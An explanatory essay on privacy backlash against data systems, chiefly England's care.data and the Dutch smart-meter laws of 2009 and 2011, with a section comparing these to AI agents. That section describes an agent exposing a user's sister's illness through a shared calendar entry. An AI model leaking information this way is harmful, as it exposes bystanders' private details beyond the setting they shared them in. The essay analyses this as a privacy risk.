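# Privacy backlash against data infrastructure and its lessons for AI agents

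## What does it mean for a privacy backlash to halt a rollout?

A privacy backlash occurs when the public, a profession or a parliament opposes a system and gives its handling of personal data as one reason. Such opposition has stopped or changed several large public projects. In 2009 the Dutch Senate refused to make smart energy meters compulsory, and in 2014 the English health service suspended care.data, a scheme for extracting family doctors' records into a national database, within weeks of starting to publicise it. Other projects went ahead despite similar objections. The question of why the outcomes differed has come up again with AI agents, which read people's messages, files and accounts and act on what they find.

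These disputes concern data-intensive infrastructure, which serves a large population and needs a steady flow of personal data to work as designed. An everyday example is an electronic travel card that charges by distance. A paper ticket shows an inspector little more than that somebody has paid, but the card's fare depends on where the holder got on and off, so the gates record both. An operator that keeps those records has a history of its passengers' movements. The operator may want that history only for billing, but the police, a marketing department or a thief may also take an interest in it. A rollout is the staged installation or activation of such a system, station by station or street by street.

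### Consent, secondary use and function creep

Under a compulsory regime, nobody can refuse. Under an opt-out regime, the operator uses a person's data unless that person objects, and under an opt-in regime, only after that person agrees. Opt-out and opt-in offer the same two choices but differ in how they treat people who do nothing, of whom there are many in a large population. An opt-in health database may miss most of the patients whose records would make it useful, while an opt-out one includes patients who have never heard of it.

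Real schemes combine compulsory and optional data sharing. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) describes how care.data contractually obliged doctors' practices to hand over records but let patients opt out. Opt-outs can also be limited. The NHS Constitution of the time gave patients the right to ask that their information not be shared, but the health service could refuse if the public interest outweighed the request.

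Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. For example, a doctor records a patient's symptoms to treat her, and a researcher later counts those symptoms across a million patients. *Community views on the secondary use of general practice data* cites broad public support for reusing health data, but casts doubt on whether that support extends to family doctors' files, which may cover a long personal relationship and more than one generation of a family.

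Function creep is the gradual addition of purposes to a system after people have accepted it for a narrower one. Hundreds of publications a year already used the term before *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defined it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does, one that transforms the system imperceptibly and is open to dispute for that reason. Each new purpose looks like a small extension of the existing ones, and eventually the system has become a different one without anyone having decided that it should. The term is also an accusation, and an operator who adds fraud detection to a payment system will probably call the change an improvement instead.

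A secondary use can be public from the first day, as research was in care.data, whereas function creep happens after the system is in place. Objectors often fear function creep that has not happened yet, and describing the current design cannot refute a prediction about what future operators will do. The current operator can only make the feared use harder, for example by not storing the data or by putting a limit into law.

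### Four outcomes

People who say a protest stopped a rollout can mean quite different things. In a withdrawal, the operator or the legislature ends the project. In a suspension, the operator pauses it and leaves open whether it will resume. In a forced redesign, the project goes ahead after outside pressure makes the operator change the data flows, the defaults or the legal basis. Changing only how the project is presented to the public does not count as a redesign. Other rollouts continue more or less as planned despite protest.

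Whether a rollout counts as halted depends on when one looks and how one defines the project. When Carter and colleagues published in January 2015, care.data was suspended and they were still discussing what it would need to succeed. Muller, Kalkman and colleagues (2021) reported in *The social licence for data-intensive health research* that the pause had ended in abandonment. The Dutch Senate blocked an obligation to accept a smart meter, but smart meters themselves survived, so it is wrong to say that "the Dutch stopped smart meters", even though the vote was a real defeat for the government.

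The word "halt" also implies causation. Large computer projects can end because of cost overruns, technical failure or changes of government. Crediting a backlash with stopping one therefore requires some evidence that the project would have continued without the objections, not just that it ended after people objected.

### Lawful and still not accepted

Several of these projects were lawful, but a system can be lawful without being legitimate, meaning that the people it affects accept that its operator is entitled to do what it does. Carter and colleagues regard care.data as such a case because Parliament had passed the necessary statute in 2012 and the activities were lawful, yet patients and doctors still did not accept the programme.

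Part of the explanation is that people judge a data system on more than its legal basis. According to research reviewed by Carter and colleagues, people's willingness to take part in medical studies depends far more on trust in whoever is asking, and on signs that the work is safe and worthwhile, than on formal rules or the details of a consent form. English confidentiality law has always allowed exceptions, but most patients have a simpler idea of what a doctor does with a secret, so a scheme can comply with the law and still go against what they expect.

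Regulators may also protect data more strictly than the public wants. The Academy of Medical Sciences, a British body that speaks for medical researchers, argued in 2006 that this was happening with patient records. If so, regulators' caution was preventing useful research without increasing public trust. Carter and colleagues doubt this argument because much of the evidence of public support came from people whom researchers had asked to consent to a specific study. Their support is weak evidence that the public would accept a scheme that enrols a whole country by default.

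### Social licence

Such a scheme is usually said to lack a social licence, meaning the public's informal permission for an activity. The public can withhold this permission even when the activity is legal. The idea has two origins.

The older one is the sociology of professions. Everett Hughes, an American sociologist writing in the 1950s, observed that society lets certain occupations do things it would not tolerate from anyone else. *Social Authority (License and Mandate)* (Schneewind, 2024) divides his theory into licence, which is what society allows members of an occupation to do, and mandate, which is their accepted claim to tell other people how to behave and think in matters touching their work. A surgeon, for example, has licence to cut and a mandate to tell patients what is wrong with them. Hughes paid particular attention to what he called guilty knowledge, which would look suspicious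 in a layperson, such as a pharmacist's understanding of poisons or a priest's knowledge of other people's sins. Society permits it on condition that the holders show they are not abusing it, and in times of unrest people start to question the privilege. The idea could easily be extended to a company or ministry that holds the intimate records of millions.

The idea's other origin is in industry. The phrase "social licence to operate" was in use before March 1997, when Jim Cooney, the mining executive at Placer Dome whom most accounts credit with it, used it at a World Bank meeting. Cooney gives the same account in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*. But Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'*, found the phrase in a doctoral thesis on colleges, a speech by a Shell director and an article on an Australian bank,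 all from 1996 and all treating it as familiar. He also traced "licence to operate", with the same meaning, to a British inquiry into business that began in 1993. The inquiry's director recalled hearing it a year earlier from a former BP manager, who said it was current in the extractive industries. Nobody knows who coined it. Mining companies made it popular after learning that a government permit would not keep a mine open if the people living next to it were opposed.

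Social licence is awkward to use as an explanation because nobody issues one or can inspect it. Its absence tends to show only when people protest, so saying that a scheme had no social licence may mean little more than that people protested. Muller and colleagues collected nine definitions from the biomedical literature, all of which named the party that receives the licence, but only three specified who grants it. Vanclay defends the term as a metaphor and opposes any attempt to measure it. He also warns that while protest shows a scheme has no licence, a rollout that meets no protest may lack one too.

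Carter and colleagues make the idea more specific by naming conditions that an outsider could check before launch. People must get something back for what they contribute, nobody may exploit them, and the activity must serve the public good. These conditions come from earlier studies of why people cooperate with research, so they do more than redescribe care.data's failure, but this doesn't establish whether they predict other failures.

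### Contextual integrity

Social licence concerns who may do something, but it is less help in working out which transfers of data will offend. The standard theory for that is contextual integrity, developed by the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) began with practices such as supermarket loyalty cards and street cameras, which made people uneasy for reasons that existing theories of privacy had trouble explaining. She argued that information ought to flow, and that a flow offends when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people gave the information. Privacy, on this account, is different from both secrecy and personal control.

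Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes such norms with five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. For example, when a patient tells her doctor about chest pains, she is both subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, the information is a symptom, and the transmission principle is confidence. If the doctor then writes to a heart specialist, the recipient changes, but such letters are an expected part of medical care. If the doctor passes the same information to a life insurer, which then raises her premium, the norm is broken even though the subject and the symptom are the same. Insurers may still see medical information in other circumstances. A health insurer needs a diagnosis to pay the bill, and an applicant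 for life cover may agree to release her file. Judging a flow therefore requires all five parameters, and the term "health data" specifies only the type of information.

Nissenbaum's examples of wrong recipients include employers and advertisers, and her reason for excluding them also applies to the insurer. Patients who fear where their words will end up may lie to their doctor, keep changing doctors, or avoid care, and then medicine fails at its purpose. The same reasoning may also justify reporting an infectious disease to health officials even if the patient objects.

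Consent has a smaller role in Nissenbaum's framework than in most privacy policies. It is one transmission principle among many, so an opt-in does not by itself make an information flow appropriate, and a flow without consent may be appropriate. Nissenbaum presumes in favor of established norms, but a practice that breaks one can still be justified. She compares the old and new practices by the interests they affect, by wider ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. Critics can object that established norms often favor the powerful, and she concedes this danger.

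Some data flows have no existing norm to break, as *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) acknowledges, so the verdict on them is indeterminate. A household's electricity use at fifteen-minute intervals is arguably one example, since hardly anyone could see it before smart meters. The five parameters also describe the movement of data, while function creep often happens inside one organisation that already holds the data. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter, and by 2019 she was coming round to the idea.

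### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over several steps, using tools and accounts on behalf of a person or organisation. The term has no legal definition, as Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* points out. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a definition based on a large language model that works with other tools and can plan, reason and take actions. The ICO's *AI'll get that* (2026), which announced its report on the subject, lists paying for goods, booking flights and helping with household finances as likely tasks for a personal agent.

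To do such things, an agent needs information that people gave in many different settings. Suppose it reads a message from the user's sister about her illness, moves a meeting so that the user can visit her, and puts the reason in a calendar entry that colleagues can open. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists exposing information to too wide an audience through a shared surface, such as a calendar, among the typical ways agents go wrong. The user's opt-in does not settle whether the flow was appropriate to the sister, a bystander who did not choose the agent. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, expect the exposure to grow as users grant agents more permissions in return for more autonomy. Agents therefore raise the same questions of default, secondary use and legitimacy as earlier data infrastructure, though differences between the systems may limit the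 comparison.

### The choice of cases

Each of the following cases involves a system meant for a large share of a population, objections specifically about personal data, and enough of a public record to establish what changed afterwards. They are not a random sample, because smart meters and care.data are in the literature precisely because they ran into trouble. A sample of famous failures can be badly misleading.

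Studying only the rollouts that stopped can make it look as if compulsion provokes the resistance that stops a rollout. Suppose that twenty out of a hundred rollouts stopped, and that eighteen of those twenty were compulsory. If seventy-two of the eighty that went ahead were also compulsory, the share is ninety per cent in both groups, and compulsion doesn't explain why some stopped. Travel cards and the surviving health record schemes partly correct for this problem, because they are cases in which people objected and the system stayed.

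They do not solve the problem, because an operator that foresaw the objections and designed around them may never have faced a backlash, so there may be no inquiry or parliamentary debate to study. That operator's experience would be among the most useful to have. Given Vanclay's point about silence, we also can't assume that the public accepted every system that drew no backlash. People may have approved of some and not noticed others.

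## Why did the Dutch Senate refuse compulsory smart meters in 2009?

The Dutch government wanted every home to have a meter that reported electricity use every fifteen minutes, and to punish anyone who declined one. The Senate would not accept this, and many senators also doubted that the meters would save enough energy to justify the plan. The lower house had passed the same plan nine months earlier with little debate about privacy.

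### What the bills required

The government began planning smart meters in 2004, according to *SmartRegions* (van Elburg, 2011), a paper from a Dutch government agency. The liberalisation of the energy market had caused administrative problems with household bills, and meters that companies could read remotely were meant to make the bills accurate. Officials later added other aims, such as easier switching between suppliers, cheaper operations and energy savings. A 2006 European directive also required member states to make available individual meters that showed customers their actual consumption, and to ensure that bills came often enough for people to regulate their use.

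The two bills parliament took up in 2008 went further. The network operator, which runs the cables and pipes in a region, would install a digital meter in every home. The meter would record electricity use every 15 minutes and gas use every hour, and send the readings to the operator. The supplier, which sells the energy, would use meter data to bill customers and advise them on saving energy. The operator could also restrict or cut off the supply remotely, and would be alerted if somebody tampered with the meter.

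*Smart metering and privacy in Europe* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2012) puts the penalty for refusing a meter at a fine of up to 17,000 euros or six months' imprisonment. The custodial penalty was technically detention, which Dutch law distinguishes from a prison sentence. A Christian Democrat senator insisted on this distinction in a Senate debate (Eerste Kamer, 2009), and his Labour colleague replied that ordinary people would see themselves as locked up either way.

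The government wanted to make smart meters compulsory because it expected only 30 to 35 per cent of small users to get one if suppliers installed them commercially. It argued that a secure supply and efficient network management required every small user to have one. Partial coverage does lose some of the savings, since an operator still has to collect readings from homes with old meters.

### What interval readings reveal

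An old meter shows a running total, so a company that reads it once a year learns one number. A smart meter produces a load curve, which is a record of consumption over time. The table gives invented readings for a weekday in the home of a woman who lives alone. Multiplying a quarter-hour reading by four gives the average power during those 15 minutes.

| Time | Each reading (kWh) | Average power (watts) | Likely explanation |
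|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–07:00 | 0.03 | 120 | Fridge and standby; asleep |
| 07:00–07:15 | 0.28 | 1,120 | Kettle, toaster, lights |
| 07:15–08:15 | 0.06 | 240 | Up and about |
| 08:15–17:45 | 0.03 | 120 | Out |
| 17:45–18:30 | 0.40 | 1,600 | Cooking |
| 18:30–23:30 | 0.08 | 320 | Lights and television |
| 23:30–24:00 | 0.03 | 120 | Asleep |

One such day proves little, because the curve would look the same if she had gone back to bed at 08:15. But a year contains 35,040 quarter-hour readings, and a pattern that recurs every working day leaves much less doubt.

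Less frequent readings reveal less. Her total for the day is 5.36 kWh, but it would be 2.88 kWh if she were away and only the fridge and standby devices were running, so a supplier that sees only daily totals could still tell when she was on holiday. A week's absence would reduce a two-monthly bill of about 320 kWh by only 17 kWh, and a drop that small could have many other causes.

*Het wetsvoorstel ‘slimme meters’* (2008), by Colette Cuijpers and Bert-Jaap Koops, legal scholars at Tilburg University, gives examples of what somebody could infer from energy use about what people do at home. Unusually high consumption every night may point to a heated waterbed. If somebody who lives alone regularly comes home in the small hours of Saturday and then uses far more energy than usual in the morning, two people may have showered. The data could also show when the house is empty, which would interest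 burglars more.

Hans Franken, the Christian Democrat who defended the bills in the Senate, replied that an operator sees how much energy a household uses, but not what it uses the energy for. He was largely right that readings every fifteen minutes don't reveal which appliances are in use. In German experiments that Cuijpers and Koops describe, identifying devices such as toasters and washing machines took readings every few minutes or seconds, which could even reveal the television channel if a film played for long enough. But in the same experiments, readings every four hours were enough to show when a person was at home, asleep or preparing meals, so Franken's reply did not answer the worry about presence and daily routine.

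### From the regulator's objection to the lower house's approval

The government had not assessed the bills' effect on privacy. In May 2008 the Consumentenbond, the main Dutch consumers' association, raised the matter with Maria van der Hoeven, the minister of economic affairs, and she asked the national data protection authority for advice. The authority replied on 17 June that the bill broke the Dutch Data Protection Act. Billing did not require quarter-hourly readings, so suppliers needed the customer's consent to get them, but the bill required operators to hand them over without it. The authority also complained that the bill did not make clear who would get which data and had no rules on security or on how long companies could keep the readings.

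Ten days later the minister proposed an amendment. Suppliers and other companies would get quarter-hourly or hourly readings only if the customer had given unambiguous consent. Operators would still collect all of these readings without consent and pass daily totals to the supplier. Members of parliament had proposed going further by making data exchange between the companies depend on consent. The minister rejected this as destructive, because customers could then block data flows that the new billing system relied on.

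The authority now considered the bills compliant with the Data Protection Act, and the lower house passed both on 3 July 2008. According to van Elburg, the house's conditions were a two-year trial period and extra features to help households save energy and generate their own electricity. Privacy hardly figured in the final discussion.

### The Tilburg study

The Consumentenbond was not satisfied and commissioned Cuijpers and Koops to test the bills against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. Their study appeared in October 2008. Its sponsor was campaigning against the bills, and it was a legal analysis based on existing research, with no measurements of its own. The test has four questions:

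1. *Does the meter interfere with privacy?* Yes. The readings are personal data, and they also give outsiders some view of what people do at home and with whom.
2. *Does the law provide for the interference?* Yes, because parliament would impose the meter by statute.
3. *Does it serve an interest that Article 8 recognises?* Yes. Saving energy and improving the energy market both contribute to the country's economic well-being.
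4. *Is it necessary in a democratic society?* The government had not shown this for the detailed readings, the daily readings or the duty to accept a meter.

A measure is "necessary" here only if it actually helps to meet a pressing social need and its benefits are in reasonable proportion to the harm (proportionality). It must also be the least intrusive measure available that would work (subsidiarity).

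The case that the meters would save energy was weak. The minister had cited field trials abroad in which households given information about their consumption saved between 0 and 15 per cent. The largest savings, of 5 to 15 per cent, came from trials with a display in the home that showed current use and cost. The Dutch design instead sent the readings to the operator, and customers could then look them up on a website. Cuijpers and Koops found no empirical evidence that this indirect feedback would save energy. The minister's figures therefore supported a less intrusive alternative, since a display can work without any detailed readings leaving the house.

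They also suggested other alternatives. Suppliers could send itemised bills, and advisers could measure consumption for a short period in households that wanted advice. Anonymised, combined data would be enough for network management. The government could also make the smart meter voluntary. A voluntary scheme might even save more energy than a compulsory one, because the new meter used more electricity than the old one and would be wasted on people who never looked at their consumption.

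On proportionality, they accepted that remote reading would make network companies more efficient, but did not consider efficiency a pressing need that could justify a significant intrusion into the home. Fighting fraud could be such a need, but the government had given no figures on how much energy fraud there was. They therefore reached no verdict on remote switching and fraud detection and asked for more research. They did not object to customers sharing readings with other companies if the customers gave explicit and informed consent.

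They also considered function creep, and thought a future government might well want electricity readings for purposes such as finding benefit fraud. Between 2004 and 2005, several Dutch municipalities and benefit agencies had matched their files with a water company's records to do this. The police could already demand electricity readings without a new law.

The weakest part of the study is its choice of standard. The study acknowledges that the European Court of Human Rights sometimes asks only whether a measure is reasonable, and has generally done so for camera surveillance and identity checks. It applied the strict test on the grounds that a careful legislator should, particularly outside the field of security. That is a sound principle for drafting laws, but it does not establish that the court would have ruled against the Netherlands, because the bills might have survived the more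 lenient test.

### Why data protection compliance did not settle the matter

The authority had tested the bills against the Data Protection Act, which governs how organisations handle personal data. The minister's amendment dealt with one aspect of that handling, who could receive the detailed readings, but not with whether the state should make people produce them. A company can handle data carefully and still have no good reason to collect it. Article 8 also protects the home and family life, and someone may feel less free at home because a company can follow her routine, even if nobody misuses the data.

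Franken disagreed, arguing that the meter could intrude on private life only through data processing, so a test of the processing was also a test under Article 8. The liberal democrat Gerard Schouw answered that the authority's standard was the Data Protection Act, and that nobody independent had checked the bills against the Convention before parliament acted. He wanted that check done first because the Convention takes precedence over Dutch statutes, and he understood that the Consumentenbond would seek a ruling if the bills passed. The state might then have to undo a national rollout it had already paid for.

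The minister made matters worse by first saying the authority had tested the bills against Article 8. It later became clear that the authority had not done so.

### Savings, cost and the penalty

The Senate began its debate on 24 March 2009, just after petitioners handed over nearly 12,000 signatures. Much of the criticism from the VVD, the free-market liberal party, had little to do with privacy. According to the Eerste Kamer's record, VVD spokeswoman Kneppers-Heijnert said that buying and installing some 12 million gas and electricity meters would cost about 2 billion euros. She added that a smart meter would use about 17 kWh a year, or 0.5 per cent of a household's consumption. That alone would cancel a quarter of a 2 per cent saving on electricity. In the second round that day, also recorded by the Eerste Kamer, another speaker said that estimates of the benefits ranged from 0.1 to 2.0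 billion euros over fifty years, although a meter lasts only fifteen.

The minister had described the expected saving of up to 2 per cent as "not hard", meaning not firmly established. The Socialist senator and economist Geert Reuten built a legal argument on this, published in *Behandeling wetsvoorstellen over "slimme energiemeters"* (Reuten, 2009). He said the government could justify the intrusion only by its benefit to economic well-being, so if the benefit was uncertain, the justification failed. Franken replied, correctly, that Article 8 requires a legitimate aim and not a guaranteed result, but he accepted that the measure's usefulness mattered for whether it was necessary. Doubts about energy savings were therefore part of the privacy case. A small or uncertain benefit is a poor reason to force people to have a meter, even if it may be reason enough to offer them one.

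The government had better arguments for the meter than for making it compulsory. Accurate readings would end disputes over estimated bills, and an operator could reduce the supply of a customer who had not paid instead of cutting it off. Labour's spokesman, Van Driel, agreed that the meters could lower peak demand and so avoid some investment in the network. Franken pointed out that telephone companies held far more sensitive data, including where customers were and whom they called. Italy had already installed smart meters in all its households.

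Kneppers-Heijnert said in the debate that planning the network's capacity did not require readings from each address, because measurements for a whole street or district would be enough, and Franken agreed. She also pointed out that the minister's criteria for evaluating the two-year trial did not include energy savings. She considered the trial only a try-out, because its outcome could speed up the compulsory rollout but not cancel it.

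Opponents also disputed that the European directive required these measures. It did not mention quarter-hourly readings or sending data out of the house, and it required states to make meters available but did not clearly require customers to accept them. The minister had interpreted "often enough" as six bills a year. A senator speaking for two small Protestant parties contrasted this with the 35,000 readings the operator would collect from each household, and asked what the readings were for.

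The penalty would probably have affected few people. The network operators promised to keep informing people who refused the meter, and said they did not want to enforce the law unless persistent refusal interfered with their duties. But senators had to judge the powers the bill granted, and the minister had not ruled out operators reporting people to the police. Labour, which liked the meter, called detention disproportionate. The Greens objected to combining vulnerable data with a compulsory rollout and a heavy penalty.

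### How the Senate obtained a new bill

The Senate was due to vote on 31 March, but the Eerste Kamer recorded that Labour asked for another round of debate to get clarity on two of the minister's statements. One was about the Article 8 test, and the other was that BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, supported the plan. In a letter of 2 April, BEUC (2009) denied that it favoured a compulsory rollout at European or national level and called such statements "clearly based on misinformation". The minister explained that she had relied on BEUC's published papers, which did praise smart metering, and had not meant to suggest that it supported compulsion across Europe. Several senators still felt misled and now had less reason to trust her on other matters.

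The Dutch Senate can accept or reject a bill but cannot amend it. Senators get around this limit by threatening to reject a bill unless the minister promises to introduce a second one, called a *novelle*, that changes it. The novelle starts in the lower house, and once both houses have passed it, the original bill takes effect in its amended form. The Senate is therefore a veto point, meaning it can stop a project outright, and it can use that power to bargain. It later rejected the national patient record altogether.

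When the debate resumed on 7 April, the VVD said it would vote against the bills unless the minister offered a *novelle* (an amending bill). The Greens and the Protestant parties also wanted people to have a choice. After a fifteen-minute adjournment, the minister offered to remove the penalty and said that people who did not want a smart meter could keep the one they had. Van Driel asked whether installation would then be entirely voluntary, and she said yes. According to the Eerste Kamer, the Senate's president suspended the bills until further notice, so the Senate never voted them down.

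There is good evidence that the objections caused this outcome. The lower house had approved compulsory meters and the government still wanted them, so only the Senate's consent was missing.

It is harder to say how much of the refusal was due to privacy. Several senators considered compulsory meters a violation of Article 8, but Labour had spoken only of "some doubts". Van Elburg attributes the view to the Senate, though the chamber as a whole made no such finding. Cuijpers and Koops give most weight to compulsion and the penalty. They were describing the influence of their own study, but the debate supports their account, since senators read passages from the study aloud to one another and argued over what the passages meant.

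Van Driel's reaction to the concession is the most telling evidence. He said that if the meters were voluntary, most of his party's objections would disappear and it would no longer need a letter from the data protection authority. The concession had not changed the meters' cost or the energy they might save. Labour could accept an expensive meter of uncertain benefit, even one that revealed a household's routine, as long as people could refuse it. The promise of 7 April did not limit what operators could collect from those who accepted a meter. That was left to the amending bills of 2010 and the law that followed in 2011.

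## What did the redesigned Dutch meter law change, and did it last?

The law the Dutch parliament accepted in February 2011 let households refuse a smart meter without penalty and stopped operators from collecting detailed readings unless the customer agreed. Households can still refuse remote reading, but they can no longer keep an old meter, and operators have found more uses for the readings of people who accepted a smart one.

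### The four choices

The government introduced two amending bills in the spring of 2010, as the minister had promised the Senate. The lower house passed them that November, and the Senate accepted the amended law on 22 February 2011. As Cuijpers and Koops describe it, each household could now choose to:

1. keep a traditional meter
2. have a smart meter but tell the operator to stop reading it remotely
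3. have a smart meter with standard readings
4. have a smart meter and consent to more detailed readings

The Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting*, the government's explanatory memorandum to one of the bills, defines the standard readings. The operator would take one reading a year for the annual bill, one whenever the customer moved house or changed supplier, and one every two months to show the household its consumption. This meant fewer than ten readings in most years, compared with 35,040 under the 2008 bills. The memorandum also allowed the operator to collect whatever data it needed for technical grid management, without specifying how much. Anything more detailed, including daily totals, required the customer's unambiguous consent, which the customer could later withdraw.

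The right to refuse had limits. If someone refused a smart meter, the operator could still replace their old meter with another one that it could not read remotely. Someone who moved into a home with a smart meter could have remote reading switched off but could not demand a different meter. The government thought swapping meters would cost too much when switching off remote reading had the same effect.

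Cuijpers and Koops thought the law had dealt with most of the privacy problem, but they saw a risk in European law, which required 80 per cent of consumers to have smart meters by 2020 if a country's cost-benefit analysis was favourable. If too many Dutch households refused a meter, the government might pressure them to accept one after all.

### Was it still an opt-out?

In *Opt-in, now that's clever!* (2011), Jaap-Henk Hoepman, a researcher at Radboud University Nijmegen, objected to the default, under which standard readings began unless a household refused the meter or asked the operator to stop reading it. He wanted operators to deliver every smart meter switched off, and to switch it off again whenever somebody new moved in, so that remote reading would start only at the resident's request. The law already made detailed readings opt-in, so his objection applied to the standard ones.

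He argued that citizens cannot avoid a system the government introduces, so the government has a special responsibility to protect them. The argument applies better to someone who moves into a home with a smart meter than to someone who is offered one and can refuse it.

Hoepman also doubted that switching a meter off "administratively", as the law put it, really disabled it. If the operator has only promised not to request data, the meter might still transmit it if somebody else requested it, or if investigators forced the operator to request it.

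He was right about the technology. *Smart metering in the Netherlands* (2019), by the computer scientists Van Aubel and Poll, explains that operators stop collecting consumption data from such a meter but can still communicate with it. They can update its software and clock, and can read it for up to ten days after installation or an update to check that it works. A household that chooses this option therefore depends on the operator following the rules, which it can avoid only by having a meter without a communication function.

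### Designs that reveal less

The simplest way to keep readings private is to show them on an in-home display, as the Tilburg study had suggested. Dutch smart meters have a port that sends a new reading to equipment in the house every ten seconds and accepts no data in return. A display plugged into it can show current use without sending anything to the operator, but a household can also plug in a device that forwards the readings to a company over the internet. Ten-second readings reveal much more than the quarter-hourly ones that worried the Senate, so the port protects privacy only if the data stay in the house.

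A display is no help to an operator that needs to know how much power a street is using. Masked aggregation can provide this figure without revealing any single home's consumption. Each meter adds a secret number, called a mask, to its reading before sending it. The masks add up to zero, so they cancel out when the operator adds the messages together. Here is an example with three homes:

| Home | Reading | Mask | Operator receives |
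|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +5 | 9 |
| B | 7 | −8 | −1 |
| C | 2 | +3 | 5 |
| Total | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The meters can create these masks without a central office that knows them all. Each pair of meters agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its mask and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B share the number 6, B and C share 2, and A and C share 1. A's mask is then 6 − 1 = +5, B's is −6 − 2 = −8, and C's is 2 + 1 = +3.

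Masks this small would leak information. If the operator knew that no mask was larger than 8, it could tell from A's message of 9 that A had used at least 1. A real system would pick masks at random from a range so large that the operator could learn nothing from one message alone. It would also need new masks for every interval. If A kept the same mask and its next message was 11, the operator would know that A's consumption had risen by 2.

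The method also has practical drawbacks. If C's message gets lost, the operator calculates a total of 8 for A and B, who used 11, so the system needs a way to repair the sum. If A and B tell the operator their readings, it can subtract them from the total of 13 to find C's, which is why groups should be large. Masked aggregation also cannot produce individual bills or show which house has a fault. Each meter would still have to report its own total from time to time.

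The Dutch system relies mainly on rules. The operator can technically read each household's figures, but the law and a code of conduct limit when it may do so.

### What was missing a decade later

Van Aubel and Poll reviewed the system ten years after the Senate debate and found that some of its design had improved. When large-scale installation began, the operators abandoned the remote off-switch because attackers might have used it to cut off homes, hospitals or police stations. They also decided against storing readings centrally. Each meter kept its quarter-hourly readings for ten days, and the operator fetched them only when a supplier or another company with the customer's permission requested them. However, a broken meter could lose the readings needed for a bill.

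But most households had no display. The British rollout provided one, while the Dutch government left displays to the market. In 2017 only 18 per cent of Dutch households with a smart meter used an app, website or display to follow their consumption, and only a quarter of these services involved a display. The other households depended on a summary from their supplier every two months. In a survey by the Dutch homeowners' association, a third of consumers said they did not receive it.

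The energy savings also fell short of expectations. The most widely cited cost-benefit analysis, commissioned by the economics ministry, put the cost of the meters at 3.3 billion euros and the benefits at 4.1 billion. Of those benefits, 1.47 billion came from expected savings of 3.2 per cent on electricity and 3.7 per cent on gas. Actual savings averaged about 1 per cent, so the senators who had doubted the savings in 2009 were right. If the benefit from energy savings shrank in proportion, it would be worth only about 0.4 billion, and the meters would cost more than their total benefits. Eneco, an energy supplier, reported savings of 3.2 per cent on electricity and 6.1 per cent on gas among users of its own display, though a company's research on its own product deserves some caution.

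Van Aubel and Poll also wanted clear rules for the ten-second readings, which pilot projects were using to let neighbourhoods balance and trade their own energy. These projects asked for explicit consent, but the researchers doubted that this would be enough in the long run, because lower prices would tempt people to share their data and sharing might eventually become the only option.

### Most households accepted the meter

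The small-scale rollout began on 1 January 2012, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken, the economics ministry. At first, operators offered smart meters only in new buildings, during major renovations, as routine replacements and to customers who asked. In March 2014, the minister reported the results to parliament and presented a draft decree for the large-scale stage (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Voorzienings- en leveringszekerheid energie*, 2014). Citizens' main request was for the decree to explain the right to refuse more clearly, according to Internetconsultatie.nl, the government's consultation website.

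Van Aubel and Poll report that nearly 3 million households had a smart meter by the end of 2016. In 2017, around 10 per cent of consumers refused one and 2 per cent had the reading switched off. One in five refusers cited press reports that the meters were inaccurate, so privacy was not everyone's reason.

According to the cost-benefit analysis, the results could change considerably if more than 20 per cent of consumers refused remote reading. Refusals stayed well below that level, which weakens the government's original case for compulsion. The low forecast for voluntary uptake was based on suppliers installing the meters commercially, but the 2011 law required operators to offer them and left the standard readings on by default. The opt-out that Hoepman criticised probably explains part of the high coverage.

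More people may switch off the reading if it starts to cost them money. In a study of grid charges that vary by time of day, the research consultancy CE Delft (2026) found that at most 15 per cent of consumers were considering switching it off. The share who actually do so could be much smaller.

### More reasons to read the meter

In 2019 Van Aubel and Poll found that operators did not seem to need individual households' consumption data to run the grid. They mostly wanted data about outages and power quality. Since then, households have bought more solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars, and operators want to know how these affect local cables.

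*Waarvoor mag de netbeheerder uw slimme meter uitlezen?* (2025), a guide from the grid operators' trade association Netbeheer Nederland, now lists 16 approved uses of meter data. Many help customers and reveal little about their daily lives. For example, an operator can use the meter's outage log to pay compensation automatically after a power cut of more than four hours. It can also check every three months how often the voltage was too high or too low.

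Operators may also use meter data to learn what people own, such as unregistered solar panels. They may read how much electricity a home feeds into the grid for one week in each season, then write to the owner, who is legally required to register the panels. The association describes this as a temporary measure that should last about three years, until the official register is at least 95 per cent accurate.

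Operators can also look for home batteries and car chargers in quarter-hourly readings that they already collect for another purpose, such as an energy app. They combine charger results by area so that nobody can tell who owns one. To find out where batteries are, an operator may use a household's readings on up to 20 days a year. It leaves out homes with monthly reading or with reading switched off.

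This is secondary use, because a customer who consents to detailed readings for an app also gives the operator a way to detect a battery, which the customer may not have had in mind. The operators do have a serious reason for wanting the information. An electric car can double a household's electricity consumption, often in the evening when the grid is already busy, and better forecasts let them dig up fewer streets.

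In one approved use, operators add up the quarter-hourly readings of enough homes to hide each one, and use only the total to plan the grid. This is similar to masked aggregation, except that masks would prevent the operator from seeing anything but the total. Here the operator has already received the individual readings, so customers must trust it to use only the total.

The 2011 law made this growth possible by allowing any reading necessary for technical management. It limited readings by their purpose, and technical management now covers more uses than it did when few homes had solar panels or batteries. The longer list of uses fits the definition of function creep quite well, although the operators publish their uses and set limits on many of them.

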